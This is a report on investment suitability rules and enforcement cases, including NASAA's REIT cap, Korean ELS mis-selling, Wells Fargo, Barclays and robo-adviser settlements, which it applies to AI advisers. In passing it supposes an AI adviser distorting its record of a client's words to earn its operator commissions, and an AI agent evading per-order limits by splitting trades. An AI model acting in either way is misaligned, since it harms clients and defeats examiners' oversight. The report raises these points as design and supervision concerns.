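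Agreeing on a uniform rule took 13 years, which supports Kaplow's point about the cost of writing rules. Discussions began in 2012, and NASAA's *Notice of Request for Public Comment Regarding a Proposed Amendment* (2016) contained the first public proposal. A second proposal, in 2022, drew about 50 different comment letters, including a form letter that 344 parties submitted. NASAA (2025) announced that its members had approved the final version on September 7, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The 2016 proposal and the final text both set the cap at 10% and differ mostly in which investments count towards it.

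Under the final text, an investor's total holdings in the REIT and similar non-traded programs cannot exceed 10% of the investor's liquid net worth at the time of purchase. Liquid net worth consists of cash, cash equivalents and easily sold securities. Gibson Dunn's *NASAA Updates Non-Traded REIT Guidelines* (2025) describes two exceptions. The cap does not apply to shares bought by reinvesting the REIT's payouts. It also generally does not apply to accredited investors, a federal category made up mostly of people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have a net worth over $1 million, excluding their home.

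If the 62-year-old's $400,000 is all in cash and listed securities, the REIT can accept at most $40,000 from the client. The $60,000 bill doesn't change this cap, because money the client will soon need still counts as liquid.

More oddly, a second limit in the same guidelines can exclude a client who has just become better able to lock money away. Investors need a net worth of at least $350,000, not counting their home, furnishings and cars, or else both a net worth and an annual income of at least $100,000. Suppose the client earns $80,000 and has no other assets and no debts. They qualify with $400,000 while they still need $60,000 of it for the bill, but not with the $340,000 they have left after paying it.

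Neither the client nor the broker can waive the cap. A state regulator can set a higher or lower limit for a particular REIT, depending on factors such as how much it borrows and how easily investors can sell. It can also extend the cap to accredited investors or waive it for good cause. The sponsor, the company behind the REIT, must justify any departure from the guidelines in its application to the state.

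A purchase below the cap can still be bad advice. Free Writings & Perspectives' *NASAA Amends REIT Guidelines* (2025) points out that a broker cannot use the REIT's compliance with the guidelines to show that a recommendation met Regulation Best Interest. The client could invest $39,000 without exceeding the cap and still have a good complaint against the broker who recommended the investment.

Compliance with the cap is easy to check against an investor's records, but regulators might not look at them. Washington's regulator has the power to examine the books of non-traded REITs but does not use it. Instead, it reviews their applications in advance and asks for changes where the documents are inadequate. Sellers must collect the figures from each investor and keep suitability records for at least six years.

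### State differences and objections to the cap

The cap becomes law only where a state adopts it, because NASAA is not a government agency. The Alabama Securities Commission's *Policy Statement Regarding Suitability Standards for Direct Participation Programs* (2025) extended the cap to a wider group of non-traded investments from January 1, 2026. Washington had no such cap until the Washington Department of Financial Institutions' *WSR 26-08-012* (2026) took effect on July 1, 2026.

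Utah's law adopted the cap automatically on January 1. But the day before, the Utah Division of Securities announced in a memo, *September 7, 2025 NASAA Statement of Policy Regarding REITs* (2025), that the state would not enforce the cap while officials considered whether it was appropriate for Utah's investors. An AI adviser that read only the text of Utah's rules would not learn that enforcement was on hold.

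Businesses objected to using one number for very different investments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Proposed Amendments to the NASAA Statement of Policy* argues that a uniform limit would unreasonably restrict investors' choice. Gibson Dunn expects a 10% cap to lead some sponsors to turn away all non-accredited investors, because checking each one's finances takes work and carries legal risk.

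There is little evidence yet on whether this will happen. Washington's regulator surveyed the industry before adopting the cap, and none of the seven respondents expected to lose sales. However, only three of the 23 REITs registered or seeking registration in the state replied.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed to override state registration requirements for all SEC-registered offerings, which would remove the state caps. Federal law already exempts sales to "qualified purchasers" from these requirements, and the SEC would define that term to include anyone who is offered or sold securities in a registered offering (Troutman Pepper Locke, *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal*, 2026). The statute requires the definition to be consistent with investor protection, and NASAA (2026) objected that the SEC's definition is not.

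### The European cap that lawmakers repealed

The European Union had a similar cap and dropped it. European long-term investment funds hold assets such as infrastructure and stakes in unlisted companies, and investors may be unable to withdraw their money for years. Under the original 2015 regulation, retail investors whose cash and financial instruments were worth no more than €500,000 could put at most 10% of those holdings into these funds, and had to invest at least €10,000 initially. Investors could not waive either condition, and the firm selling the fund had to ensure that they met both, based on what they disclosed about their finances.

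These limits had strange effects near both thresholds. An investor with €99,000 could not invest at all, because 10% of that, €9,900, was below the minimum. An investor with €500,000 could invest up to €50,000, while someone with one euro more had no cap.

By October 2021, regulators had authorized only 57 of the funds, with about €2.4 billion in assets. EU lawmakers concluded that the minimum and the cap were keeping ordinary investors out, and removed both through an amending regulation that applied from January 10, 2024. Sellers must still assess whether a fund suits each retail investor, and must give a written warning if the fund's life exceeds ten years.

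American regulators adopted their cap after complaints about a product that had sold well, while the EU repealed its cap to increase sales of a different product. Neither decision shows whether 10% is the right limit. Low sales in Europe are weak evidence against the cap because the original regulation also tightly restricted what the funds could own. The 2023 amendment relaxed those restrictions as well as repealing the cap.

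### China's client and product grades

China's system grades both the client and the product. Firms commonly use a questionnaire to place clients in one of five grades, from C1 (most cautious) to C5. They grade products from R1 (safest) to R5. A C3 client matches products graded R1, R2 or R3.

The securities regulator's rules, in force since 2017, prohibit firms from initiating recommendations of products above an ordinary investor's grade. A C3 client can still ask for an R4 product, but the firm must first tell the client that it is unsuitable and give a special written warning about the risk. If the client insists, the firm can sell it. But firms cannot sell an investor in the lowest risk category a product above that investor's grade, even if the investor asks. Firms must keep their matching records and warnings for at least 20 years.

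The 2018 rules for banks' wealth-management products were stricter. A bank could sell a client only products at or below the client's grade, and had to build this restriction into its sales system. A similar check between an AI agent and a brokerage account could block any order that broke a hard constraint, even if the agent's reasoning supported the order.

Further measures from the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, took effect on February 1, 2026. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, write that the measures aim to unify suitability rules for the products of institutions under this regulator. Other Han Kun lawyers, 李, 权 and colleagues (2025), explain in *金监消保重磅新规，《金融机构产品适当性管理办法》解读* that the measures cover insurance and investment products that can lose part of the client's original investment. Firms must match products to clients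 based on the product's risk and the client's needs, finances and capacity to take risk. The measures do not apply to institutions that the securities regulator supervises.

Matching is only as reliable as the client's and product's risk grades. China Securities Journal (2026) reported that a wealth-management company had graded one of its products R3. One sales channel kept that grade, but another labeled the product R2, so a C2 client would match it in the second channel but not the first. The R2 label also tended to make the product's managers invest more cautiously, although the rules did not require them to.

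An operations manager at another company told the newspaper that a uniform grading standard would be hard to write because a product's risk depends on, among other things, its mix of assets, the leverage in its derivatives and its bonds' sensitivity to interest rates. Zeng Gang, whom the newspaper also interviewed, suggested splitting grades into narrower ones, such as R2a and R2b, with figures for volatility and the proportion in shares. This would make products within a grade more alike, but it would also create more boundaries that could be disputed.

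A client's grade has similar problems. A single questionnaire answer can separate C2 from C3, which gives a salesperson a reason to influence the grade. Enforcement cases show that some have manipulated grades. Even an honest grade can miss the most important fact. If the 62-year-old's answers produced a C4 grade, a share fund graded R4 would match all $400,000, including the $60,000 for the bill.

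### When clients can insist

An investor's right to buy an unsuitable product usually depends on whether the seller recommended it. Since 2024, EU retail investors can buy a long-term fund assessed as unsuitable for them, but only if the seller is not giving advice and the investor expressly consents. American suitability duties do not cover orders the customer initiates, but the REIT cap does because it limits the purchase itself.

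British guidance covers "insistent clients", who receive a recommendation but want to do something else. The adviser should explain that the transaction goes against the recommendation, why the adviser did not recommend it, and what the risks are. The client should then acknowledge this, in their own words if possible. A sentence such as "I know I may not be able to sell this before I retire" is better evidence of understanding than a ticked box.

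Under NASAA's guidelines, a REIT may ask investors to sign a statement that they meet the income and net worth requirements, but it may not require them to sign that the investment is suitable for them. Investors know their own income, and an examiner can check it. The seller has to judge suitability, and the guidelines prohibit agreements that would shift this duty to the investor.

With a language-model adviser, it may be hard to tell whose idea a purchase was. Suppose the 62-year-old asks which investments pay the highest income. The chatbot describes non-traded REITs enthusiastically, and the client replies, "Buy me $40,000 of one." If only the final instruction were recorded, the purchase would look like the client's own idea. An examiner would need the whole conversation to see that the chatbot had suggested it.

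## Enforcement cases in which suitability checks failed

When the risk questionnaire ruled a client out of a product, staff at one South Korean bank told the client so, then quietly prompted them to say "I want to subscribe to this product." This made the sale look like the client's own idea, and it went ahead even though the bank's check had worked.

Most of the firms in the cases below had some check on suitability, but the checks failed for different reasons. Some client profiles lacked important facts, and staff altered others. Some sellers did not understand the product, some reviewed each trade but never the whole series, and some relied on a misleading risk label. In the robo-adviser cases, regulators objected to what the firms had told clients, not to a mismatch between the advice and a client's profile.

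### Korean banks and the Hong Kong index

The Korean client was buying an equity-linked security, which typically pays a fixed return unless a share index falls below a set level. If it does, the investor can lose the same percentage as the index. Korean banks and securities firms had sold 19.3 trillion won (about $14 billion) of these securities since 2021 linked to Hong Kong's H Index, which tracks mainland Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *Regulator finalizes $276 mil. penalties on banks, securities firms over mis-selling* (2026). KB Kookmin Bank alone sold 8.2 trillion won. The index then lost more than half its value. Securities that matured in January and February 2024 cost investors 1.2 trillion won, according to *HSCEI-linked ELS sellers to compensate losses up to 100%*.

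The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects Korean financial firms, spent two months examining the sellers and published its findings in March 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *The Many Faces of "Mis-selling"* describes many of the findings, identifying the banks only by letter. Sellers had to consider six items when assessing a client. One bank asked about the purpose of the investment but didn't score the answer, so choosing "retirement fund preparation" had no effect on a client's grade. Clients who wanted to preserve their principal could still buy if their assets and income were high enough, and clients who planned to invest for less than a year could buy if their other answers scored well.

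A form can fail in this way without any dishonesty. Suppose a questionnaire gives up to 20 points each for assets, income, experience, time horizon and attitude to loss, and a product requires 60 points. A client who cannot accept any loss scores 0 for attitude to loss, but could score 20 for assets, 20 for income, 15 for experience and 10 for time horizon. The client passes with 65 points because points on the other questions offset the zero for attitude to loss.

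Korea's regulators have since tried to correct this. The Financial Services Commission's *Authorities Propose Comprehensive Measures to Prevent Mis-selling of Highly Complex Investment Products* (2025) told firms to examine all six items and to use a "factoring-out method" as well as scoring when they sell highly complex products. Factoring out presumably means that some answers exclude a client whatever the total score. The 62-year-old's need for $60,000 within a year could then block a sale by itself. Firms must use both methods "in a balanced way", which leaves room for argument about which answers should exclude a client.

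Some staff changed the client's profile, which better scoring would not have stopped. One salesperson told an 87-year-old that clients who ticked a preference for deposits could not buy the product, "so we upgraded your investment propensity to allow subscription". At another bank, after a client said that visiting the branch was difficult, a salesperson filled in and signed the questionnaire and application, and a colleague posed as the client in the recording of the sale. Both sales would have looked suitable to an examiner who saw only the finished forms.

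These salespeople recorded the clients' answers while under pressure to sell. One bank raised its 2021 target for wealth-management trust fees by 56.9% from 2020. Some banks gave branches credit for up to twice the fees they earned on high-risk products. A language-model adviser could have a similar conflict of interest if it interviewed the client, graded the answers and earned its operator a commission. An examiner would then need the client's original words, because the adviser's summary could be distorted in the same way as its recommendation.

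The information about the product was also unreliable. The issuer of one security had calculated how often it would have lost money over the previous 20 years. The bank selling it used 10 years instead, which left out the 2007 financial crisis and reduced the loss rate to 0%. Even clients who described their risk tolerance perfectly would have had no way to tell whether the product exceeded it.

### How much the Korean banks paid

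In May 2024, an FSS committee decided one test case for each of five banks. It set compensation at 65% of the investor's loss for NongHyup, 60% for KB Kookmin, 55% for Shinhan and Standard Chartered, and 30% for Hana, according to The Korea Times' *HK-tied ELS compensation rate determined at 30-65%* (2024). The committee considered each bank's violations, including breaches of the suitability rules, and the investor's experience and reason for depositing the money. Banks had already begun in April to offer investors 20–50% of their losses, based on FSS standards, and holders of 97.2% of accounts had accepted by March 2026, according to Financial News' *97% of H-Index ELS Investors Agree to Voluntary Compensation* (2026).

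On November 4, 2026, the Financial Services Commission fined seven banks and six securities firms about 371 billion won, of which the banks owed 362 billion. It found that banks had left out simulated returns and explained the risks poorly, and that some had recommended products without considering clients' finances (임, 2026, *홍콩 ELS 사태 과징금 3712억 확정…은행권 1조원 넘게 감경*).

The FSS reportedly started with a penalty of about 4 trillion won for the banks. This fell to about 2 trillion, then 1.4 trillion, then 600 billion and finally 362 billion (임, 2026, *홍콩 ELS 사태 3년 만에 결론…불완전판매 제재 '새 기준'*). The FSS revised its assessment of the banks' motives and methods, and the regulators gave weight to the compensation the banks had already paid. The regulators also discussed how to treat sales made during a grace period after the consumer protection law took effect.

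The fines and the test cases are both poor measures of how badly each bank checked suitability. Hana's fine equaled 4.4% of its sales of the products, compared with 2.1% for KB Kookmin and 1.6% for Shinhan. Yet Hana had to pay the lowest share of the loss in the test cases. The result of a test case depends on one investor's circumstances, while a fine also reflects legal arguments and what the bank did afterwards.

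The commission's findings are a regulator's decision, not a settlement or court judgment, and the banks could still challenge them in court. A bank official told 임 that a challenge seemed unlikely after such a large reduction.

### A written policy that advisers did not follow

The SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Clearing Services, LLC* (2020) describes how advisers in Wells Fargo's brokerage and advisory businesses recommended single-inverse exchange-traded funds to thousands of clients for whom the funds were a poor fit. The businesses had many clients' risk tolerances on file and a sensible written policy on these funds.

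A single-inverse fund aims to return the opposite of its index's return each day, so it should gain 1% on a day when the index falls by 1%. Because the fund resets each day, its return over a longer period can be quite different from the opposite of the index's return. Suppose an index falls by 10% one day, from 100 to 90, and rises by 11.1% the next, back to 100. A $100 investment in the inverse fund grows to $110 and then loses 11.1%, which leaves $97.78, a loss of 2.2% even though the index is unchanged. After ten such pairs of days, the investor would have lost about 20%.

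Wells Fargo had already been warned about such funds. FINRA told firms in 2009 that they were typically unsuitable for ordinary clients who planned to hold them for more than a day. In 2012, Wells Fargo firms paid over $2.7 million in fines and restitution for earlier failures with similar products. Under the company's 2012 policy, clients should not typically hold the funds for more than one trading session, and advisers had to consider whether a client had relevant experience, could afford and was willing to bear large losses, and would monitor the investment daily.

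Wells Fargo did not require training on the funds. Some advisers who recommended them did not know the policy, and neither did a regional compliance supervisor whose job was to review purchases for suitability. A Wells Fargo research analyst warned that high volatility was "toxic" for these products, but the company did not pass the analyst's guidance on to all the advisers recommending them. Some advisers checked the funds' prices every day, but this was not enough to show how a client's position had performed since purchase.

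Between April 2012 and September 2019, Wells Fargo recommended the funds to more than 42,000 retail accounts that held them long term. About 4,900 of these accounts belonged to clients who had reported a conservative or moderate risk tolerance and who made their own final decisions on trades. In 2017, a branch examiner raised concerns about an adviser who had recommended that clients hold the funds for up to five years, but the problems continued for about two more years.

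Wells Fargo paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC put the money into a fund to repay cautious and moderate clients for losses on positions held longer than 30 days in accounts the advisers did not control.

Software could have caught much of this, because account records contain the name of each fund and the date of purchase. Wells Fargo had no alert for long-held inverse funds. Because the policy said "typically", an alert after one day would have called for a review rather than an automatic sale. A developer could repeat Wells Fargo's mistake by putting the same policy in a language model's instructions without having anything outside the model check what clients hold.

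### High-risk bonds for retirees

The case against Western International Securities, a California brokerage, is the best-known early test of Regulation Best Interest. From July 2020 to April 2021, the firm sold $13.3 million of L Bonds, which GWG Holdings issued to finance a business built on life insurance policies. GWG described the bonds as high risk, hard to resell and suitable only for people with substantial financial resources.

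The SEC (2022) sued Western and five of its brokers, alleging that they had not done enough to understand the bonds' risks, rewards and costs. If so, the recommendations failed the reasonable-basis test whatever the client's profile. The SEC also alleged that many buyers were on fixed incomes and had moderate risk tolerances, that the brokers had no reasonable basis for recommending the bonds to at least seven particular customers, and that Western's written procedures were inadequate.

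The defendants argued that the regulation was too vague for brokers to know how much research it required. The SEC asked the court to strike this defense and others, but the court refused, according to The Texas Lawbook. The defendants could therefore keep making these arguments, though the court had not decided whether they were right.

Both sides then settled. The SEC (2024) announced that Western would pay a $160,000 penalty and give up $34,468 in commissions and fees, plus interest. The five brokers would each pay a $12,500 penalty and return their commissions from the sales. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. The $34,468 covered only what the firm had kept from those five brokers' sales, while InvestmentNews put the firm's revenue from the bonds at about $187,000.

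Emerson Equity, the firm that managed the sale of the bonds, also settled with the SEC, for a $100,000 penalty and $5,000 in repayments and interest. InvestmentNews' *SEC claims California broker-dealer and advisor, biggest sellers of GWG bonds* (2025) reports that the bonds were almost worthless by then. Western's customers might have lost money even if its brokers had studied the bonds carefully, and after careful study the brokers might still have recommended them to a few wealthy customers. The case therefore depended on what the brokers knew and did when they made the recommendations. The settlement did not clarify how much work the regulation requires, which a trial might have done.

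### Many trades that looked acceptable one at a time

A firm that checks each trade separately can miss a series of trades that is harmful as a whole. In November 2021, FINRA ordered Aegis Capital, a New York brokerage, to pay about $2.8 million, including $1.7 million in restitution to 68 customers. FINRA found that eight of the firm's brokers had traded excessively in the accounts of 31 customers. Those accounts had an average annual turnover rate of 34.9, compared with a usual warning level of 6, and an average cost-to-equity ratio of 71.6%, compared with a usual warning level of 20%.

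At that turnover rate, the brokers bought the equivalent of the whole account about every ten days. The customers' investments had to gain 71.6% a year just to cover the costs, which came to more than $2.9 million in all. FINRA found that Aegis's supervisors did not respond properly to alerts and customer complaints. Aegis settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Most of these trades may have looked ordinary on their own. Selling one large company's shares and buying another's might suit almost any customer who invests in stocks, so a reviewer who saw only that order would have no reason to stop it. The harm came from repeating similar trades a week or two later, so the firm needed to total each account's purchases and costs.

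The SEC sued Donald Fowler of J.D. Nicholas & Associates in 2017 for recommending that customers buy shares and sell them shortly afterwards. It argued that the strategy's costs were so high that Fowler had no reasonable basis for recommending it to anyone. A jury found Fowler liable in 2019, and the trial court imposed a penalty of $1.95 million, or $150,000 for each of 13 customers. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment in 2021. Unlike most of the other cases here, this one went to trial, where the broker could contest the evidence.

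The Korean inspections also found that some banks applied their limits on how much a client could buy to each issue of equity-linked securities separately. A client's total exposure to the same index could therefore keep growing while each purchase stayed within its limit. At one of these banks, 1,620 clients had overlapping investments of 300 million won (about $220,000) or more.

An AI agent could get around a limit in the same way without intending to. Robinhood lets customers cap how much their agents trade at a time, but a $10,000 cap on each order doesn't stop an agent from investing all of the 62-year-old's $400,000 in 40 orders. The cash rule suggested earlier for the $60,000 would catch this. A rule against excessive trading is harder to write, because someone must also choose a time period and decide how much trading within it is too much.

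### Barclays and two funds with reassuring names

Between July 2006 and November 2008, Barclays sold two Aviva funds, the Global Cautious Income Fund and the Global Balanced Income Fund, to 12,331 people in Britain. They invested £692 million, an average of about £56,000 each. Advisers also use "cautious" and "balanced" to describe clients' attitudes to risk, so a fund could look like an obvious match for a client because of its name.

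The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, found that Barclays had not ensured that the funds suited customers' aims, finances, knowledge and experience. Many of these customers were investing their retirement savings. Barclays' training did not adequately explain the risks to sales staff, and its brochures could mislead customers. The bank had identified possible unsuitable sales by June 2008 but did not act on them properly.

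In January 2011, the regulator fined Barclays £7.7 million. The fine would have been £11 million if Barclays had not settled early. Barclays had already paid about £17 million in compensation, and the regulator estimated that the bank might owe up to £42 million more.

An accurate client profile would not have protected these customers if the adviser matched it to a misleading product label. Suppose the 62-year-old answers every question truthfully and is graded "cautious". A program that compares this grade with a fund's name will approve the Global Cautious Income Fund and record a match. The program needs data on how much the fund could lose and how quickly the client could withdraw the money. Risk labels were also unreliable for the Chinese product, which two sales channels graded differently.

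Using past losses as the label would not solve the problem, because the result depends on which years the firm includes. The Korean bank's 0% loss rate was also based on historical data. A label is more useful if it comes with the date and period of its data and the largest loss it is supposed to cover, so that an examiner can recalculate it.

### Robo-advisers whose revenue influenced the portfolio

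In the SEC's largest robo-adviser settlement, three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repayments and interest. Their robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

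From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would reduce clients' returns under most market conditions for the same amount of risk. Schwab did not admit or deny the findings.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) concerns a similar robo-adviser account, which also charged no advisory fee and held 30% of each client's money in cash. An outside brokerage placed the cash at banks, including Ally's, and passed part of the interest to an Ally affiliate. The SEC found that Ally chose 30% partly to make up for the missing fee. Ally advertised the cash as a buffer against risk but did not disclose this reason. From September 2019 to September 2022, Ally recommended this account by default to new robo-adviser clients.

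Ally had also told clients that it based its portfolio management on Modern Portfolio Theory, a method for finding the mix of investments with the highest expected return at a given level of risk. But it used the theory only for the 70% not held in cash. A client could therefore get an optimized portfolio of shares and bonds inside an account whose overall mix partly served to generate revenue for Ally.

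Ally paid a $500,000 penalty, again without admitting or denying the findings. The money went to the US Treasury rather than to clients, but Ally had to send each affected client a copy of the order.

The cost of holding too much cash can be hard to see. Suppose bonds yield 4%, cash pays 1%, and a robo-adviser moves 20% of a $340,000 portfolio from bonds to cash. The client loses $2,040 a year in expected income, the same as an annual fee of 0.6% of the portfolio. A check for excessive risk would miss this loss, because cash is safer than bonds.

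Some clients would have been better off with the cash. With 30% of $400,000 in cash, the 62-year-old would have $120,000 available, twice the amount of the bill. But Ally would not have based the 30% on the bill, and a 35-year-old with no such expense would have got the same share. If Ally had halved the allocation for business reasons, the 62-year-old's cash would have fallen to $60,000, just enough to pay the bill.

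The robo-adviser Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have fallen in value so that the client can deduct the losses from taxable gains. US tax law generally disallows the deduction for a wash sale, in which the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for trades that might trigger a wash sale, but the SEC (2018) found that for more than three years it had not done so. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the strategy.

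The 31% figure counts accounts with at least one wash sale, so it does not mean that clients lost 31% of their tax benefits. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered advertising and compliance failures, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The promise was precise enough that anyone with a client's complete trading records could test it by looking for purchases within 30 days of a sale at a loss. Wealthfront could have run the same search before each order.

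### What follows from the robo-adviser cases

The Schwab, Ally and Wealthfront cases show that an automated adviser can apply the same program consistently to every client while its operator misdescribes what the program does. They provide little evidence on whether robo-advisers match clients to portfolios accurately, because the SEC did not accuse any of the three firms of giving a client a portfolio that did not match the client's profile.

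Disclosure also corrects only part of the problem. In August 2025, Ally updated its disclosures to explain its conflict of interest over the cash. The SEC's order did not require it to change the 30% cash allocation. Clients who read and understand the new disclosure can choose another account, but the rest may keep the same portfolio at the same cost. Under a best-interest duty, an examiner could in principle go further and ask whether the firm would have chosen 30% without the revenue, but would need evidence of how the firm chose the number.

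An examiner could not tell from the code alone why a program puts 30% in cash, because the code looks the same whether the firm chose the number to protect clients or to earn interest. Internal emails, revenue forecasts and tests of other allocations could show the reason. With a language-model adviser, an examiner would also want to see the instructions and training data, because a preference for the operator's products might not appear as a number anywhere. It would also help to compare the model's advice with and without the commission.

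A hard constraint on each client's risk would not solve this conflict either. The adviser could obey it and still choose the permitted portfolio that paid its operator most, such as one with the more expensive of the two bond funds described earlier. To prevent this, the operator has to keep its own revenue out of the choice between permitted portfolios, which is a separate task from keeping the $60,000 safe.

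### Why cases give no failure rate

Regulators tend to investigate after losses, complaints or press coverage, so they may never notice the sale of an unsuitable product that happens to make money. Suppose two banks sell equally risky securities to equally cautious clients, but one bank's securities are linked to an index that falls by half and the other's to an index that rises. The first bank may face thousands of complaints and a large fine, while the second may have satisfied clients despite making the same mistakes.

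A regulator's choice of charges also affects which failures become visible. Undisclosed revenue is often easier to prove than a poor choice between 30% and 60% in shares, because documents can show what a firm earned and what it told clients. That may be one reason the robo-adviser cases concern disclosure. The SEC may have brought no suitability charge in these cases because the portfolios were suitable, or because a disclosure case was easier to bring.

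Settlements are also hard to interpret, since a firm may settle because the evidence against it is strong or because a trial would cost more than the penalty. A settled order can still contain useful details, such as Wells Fargo's missing alerts, but no court has tested them. Of the cases described here, only Fowler ended in a verdict. The Korean findings came from inspections, and the Western allegations came from a complaint that never reached trial.

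Even exact numbers from a case are hard to turn into a rate of unsuitable advice. About 4,900 of the Wells Fargo accounts belonged to cautious or moderate clients. Dividing this by the 42,000 accounts that held the funds gives about 12%, but only the larger number includes accounts in which advisers could trade without asking. Neither number counts clients who received suitable advice about something else. Barclays received 1,730 complaints, about one for every seven buyers, but some unhappy customers never complain and some complaints are unfounded.

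The amounts paid are also a poor guide to how often advice is unsuitable. Schwab's settlement was 374 times as large as Ally's penalty, but Schwab was a much bigger business, and its payment included money it had earned from the cash. Western and its five brokers together paid $222,500 in penalties for $13.3 million in bond sales. To estimate how often advice is unsuitable, a supervisor needs a sample of clients chosen without regard to whether they lost money or complained.

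## Records, file reviews and examinations

Supervisors estimate how often advice is unsuitable by selecting client files and judging the advice in each. A British review rated about 4% of advice unsuitable, while an Australian one found that 91% of files did not comply with the law. Much of this gap comes from how the reviewers chose the files and what they counted as a failure. Reviewers also depend heavily on what the adviser wrote down.

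### What brokers and advisers must write down

In the United States, a broker who leaves out a profile factor needs a reason "documented with specificity", according to the text of Rule 2111 in BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Suitability Rule and the Unsophisticated Investor*, but usually doesn't need a written reason for the recommendation itself. A file could therefore include the reason for not asking about tax but no reason for putting 60% of the money into shares.

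"Specificity" gives an examiner facts to check, such as "the client has $200,000 in a savings account at another bank and expects no large bills for five years." An examiner can't test "liquidity not relevant" on its own.

Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to keep a record of the information they collect from each customer and the information they provide to that customer. The SEC encouraged brokers to record the basis for their recommendations too, but did not require it.

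Under EU law, a firm that advises a retail client must provide a suitability report before each trade, setting out the advice and how it fits the client's objectives and circumstances. The report must refer to the investment term and the client's knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. If the client buys by phone or online, the firm can send the report immediately afterwards, as long as the client agreed to this and could have delayed the purchase to receive the report first.

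A report can cover all these headings and still be useless if it isn't specific to the client. "This fund matches your balanced risk profile and five-year horizon" could go to thousands of clients, and it doesn't mention the 62-year-old's $60,000 bill.

### Records of the program itself

When a program gives the advice, an examiner needs records of the program as well as of the client. The SEC staff's 2017 guidance on robo-advisers, reproduced in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), suggests written policies for testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards. Firms should also check that the code does what they told clients it does, and consider telling clients about changes to it that could materially affect their portfolios.

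The staff's suggestions don't have the force of law, as lawyers at Morgan Lewis point out, and the staff set no minimum number of questions for a client questionnaire. The lawyers recommend that firms document why they chose each question. A firm that did this thoroughly might notice that it had no question about cash the client will need within a year.

In Regulatory Guide 255, published in 2016, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) expects firms to keep design documents that explain the purpose and scope of their algorithms, with decision trees or decision rules where relevant. Firms should also keep their test plans, test cases and results, and be able to reconstruct any change to an algorithm over seven years. ESMA's guidelines contain a similar list. Both regulators expect a firm to suspend its automated advice if it finds an error that could make the advice unsuitable.

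Decision trees suit robo-advisers because an examiner can follow their programs step by step. A language-model adviser has no decision tree, so test cases matter more. Its operator could write profiles for several hundred imaginary clients, decide in advance which recommendations would be unacceptable for each, and rerun all the tests whenever it changed the model or its instructions. The change log would have to include changes to the instructions, because one new sentence in them can alter the advice.

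### A good record for the 62-year-old

Suppose an adviser keeps $60,000 of the client's money in cash and recommends putting 30% of the other $340,000 in shares. Two years later the client complains, and an examiner who has never met either of them opens the file.

A good file would start with the client's own words and their dates, such as "I need $60,000 by next March to pay a bill." It would also include the tick for "above-average risk" and the conversation that followed, in which the adviser pointed out the conflict and the client explained that they could tolerate swings in their retirement savings but not in the money for the bill.

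It would also contain a figure for "too large a loss". Perhaps the client and adviser worked out that losing more than $50,000 would mean postponing retirement. The adviser assumed that shares could fall by 35% while everything else held its value. The largest acceptable share allocation is then $50,000 divided by 35% of $340,000, or 42%. The recommended 30% is within this limit, and 60% is not.

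The examiner can redo this calculation and dispute it. If shares fell by 50%, the 30% portfolio would lose $51,000, slightly more than the client could accept. The adviser may have had good reasons for planning for a 35% fall, but the file should state them and identify the person who chose the number or the version of the program that supplied it.

Finally, the orders and daily balances would show whether the adviser did what it recommended. Even this file could not prove that the client understood the advice or that the $50,000 figure was realistic.

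### What British reviewers found

For *Assessing suitability* (2011), the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, re-examined investment files it had reviewed between March 2008 and September 2010. It had judged 366 of them unsuitable, and in 199 of these (54%) the investments did not match the risk the customer was willing and able to take.

That 54% is a share of the failures, so it does not measure how often advice fails. The FSA also warned that the files might not represent the market, because it had sometimes focused on higher-risk firms. Some files came from reviews of particular problems, such as structured products backed by Lehman Brothers.

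One cause was that many advisers failed to take proper account of a customer's capacity for loss, though most considered attitude to risk. Another was that some had no reliable way to identify customers who should keep their money in cash. Some also concentrated on attitude to risk without considering whether the customer would do better to repay debts.

The FSA also examined 11 risk-profiling tools, which are structured methods for grading a customer's risk, often questionnaires with automatic scoring. Nine were highly likely to give a wrong result in certain circumstances. Common faults in questionnaires included poor answer options, inappropriate weights and scoring so sensitive that a small change in an answer could move the customer to another grade. The FSA did not measure how often those circumstances arose, so its findings don't show how many customers got the wrong grade. The FSA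 finalized its guidance that March with only minor wording changes, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*.

One firm had a simple check that would work for AI advisers too. It regularly counted how many customers fell into each risk category and compared the results with what it would expect from its customer base. It also tracked how often the final category differed from the tool's result, and by how much. If an AI adviser graded 70% of recent retirees as "adventurous", its operator would have reason to suspect a problem without reading any files.

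The FCA designed its next large review, *The Assessing Suitability Review* (2017), to measure the whole market. It examined 1,142 pieces of pension and investment advice that 656 firms had given in 2015. It grouped firms by size, picked firms at random within each group, and then picked files at random from each firm's list of new business. Most firms supplied only one file. The FCA weighted the results to reflect the mix of advice across the market.

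The FCA rated 93.1% of the advice suitable, 4.3% unsuitable and 2.5% unclear. The 95% confidence interval for the share of suitable advice was 91.2% to 94.7%. Advice was "unclear" when the file lacked enough information to decide, which the FCA treated as a breach of the rules in itself.

The problems the FCA did find tended to involve risk profiling or "replacement business", in which an adviser persuades a customer to swap one product for another. Some customers gave up valuable guarantees for no good reason. The review covered only individual recommendations, so it did not measure how well firms managed portfolios over time.

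### What Australian reviewers found

ASIC reached much harsher conclusions. Its *Financial advice* (2018) examined advice from five of the country's largest financial institutions, all of which both advised customers and sold their own products. In-house products made up 21% of the products on the institutions' approved lists but attracted 68% of the money customers invested after receiving advice.

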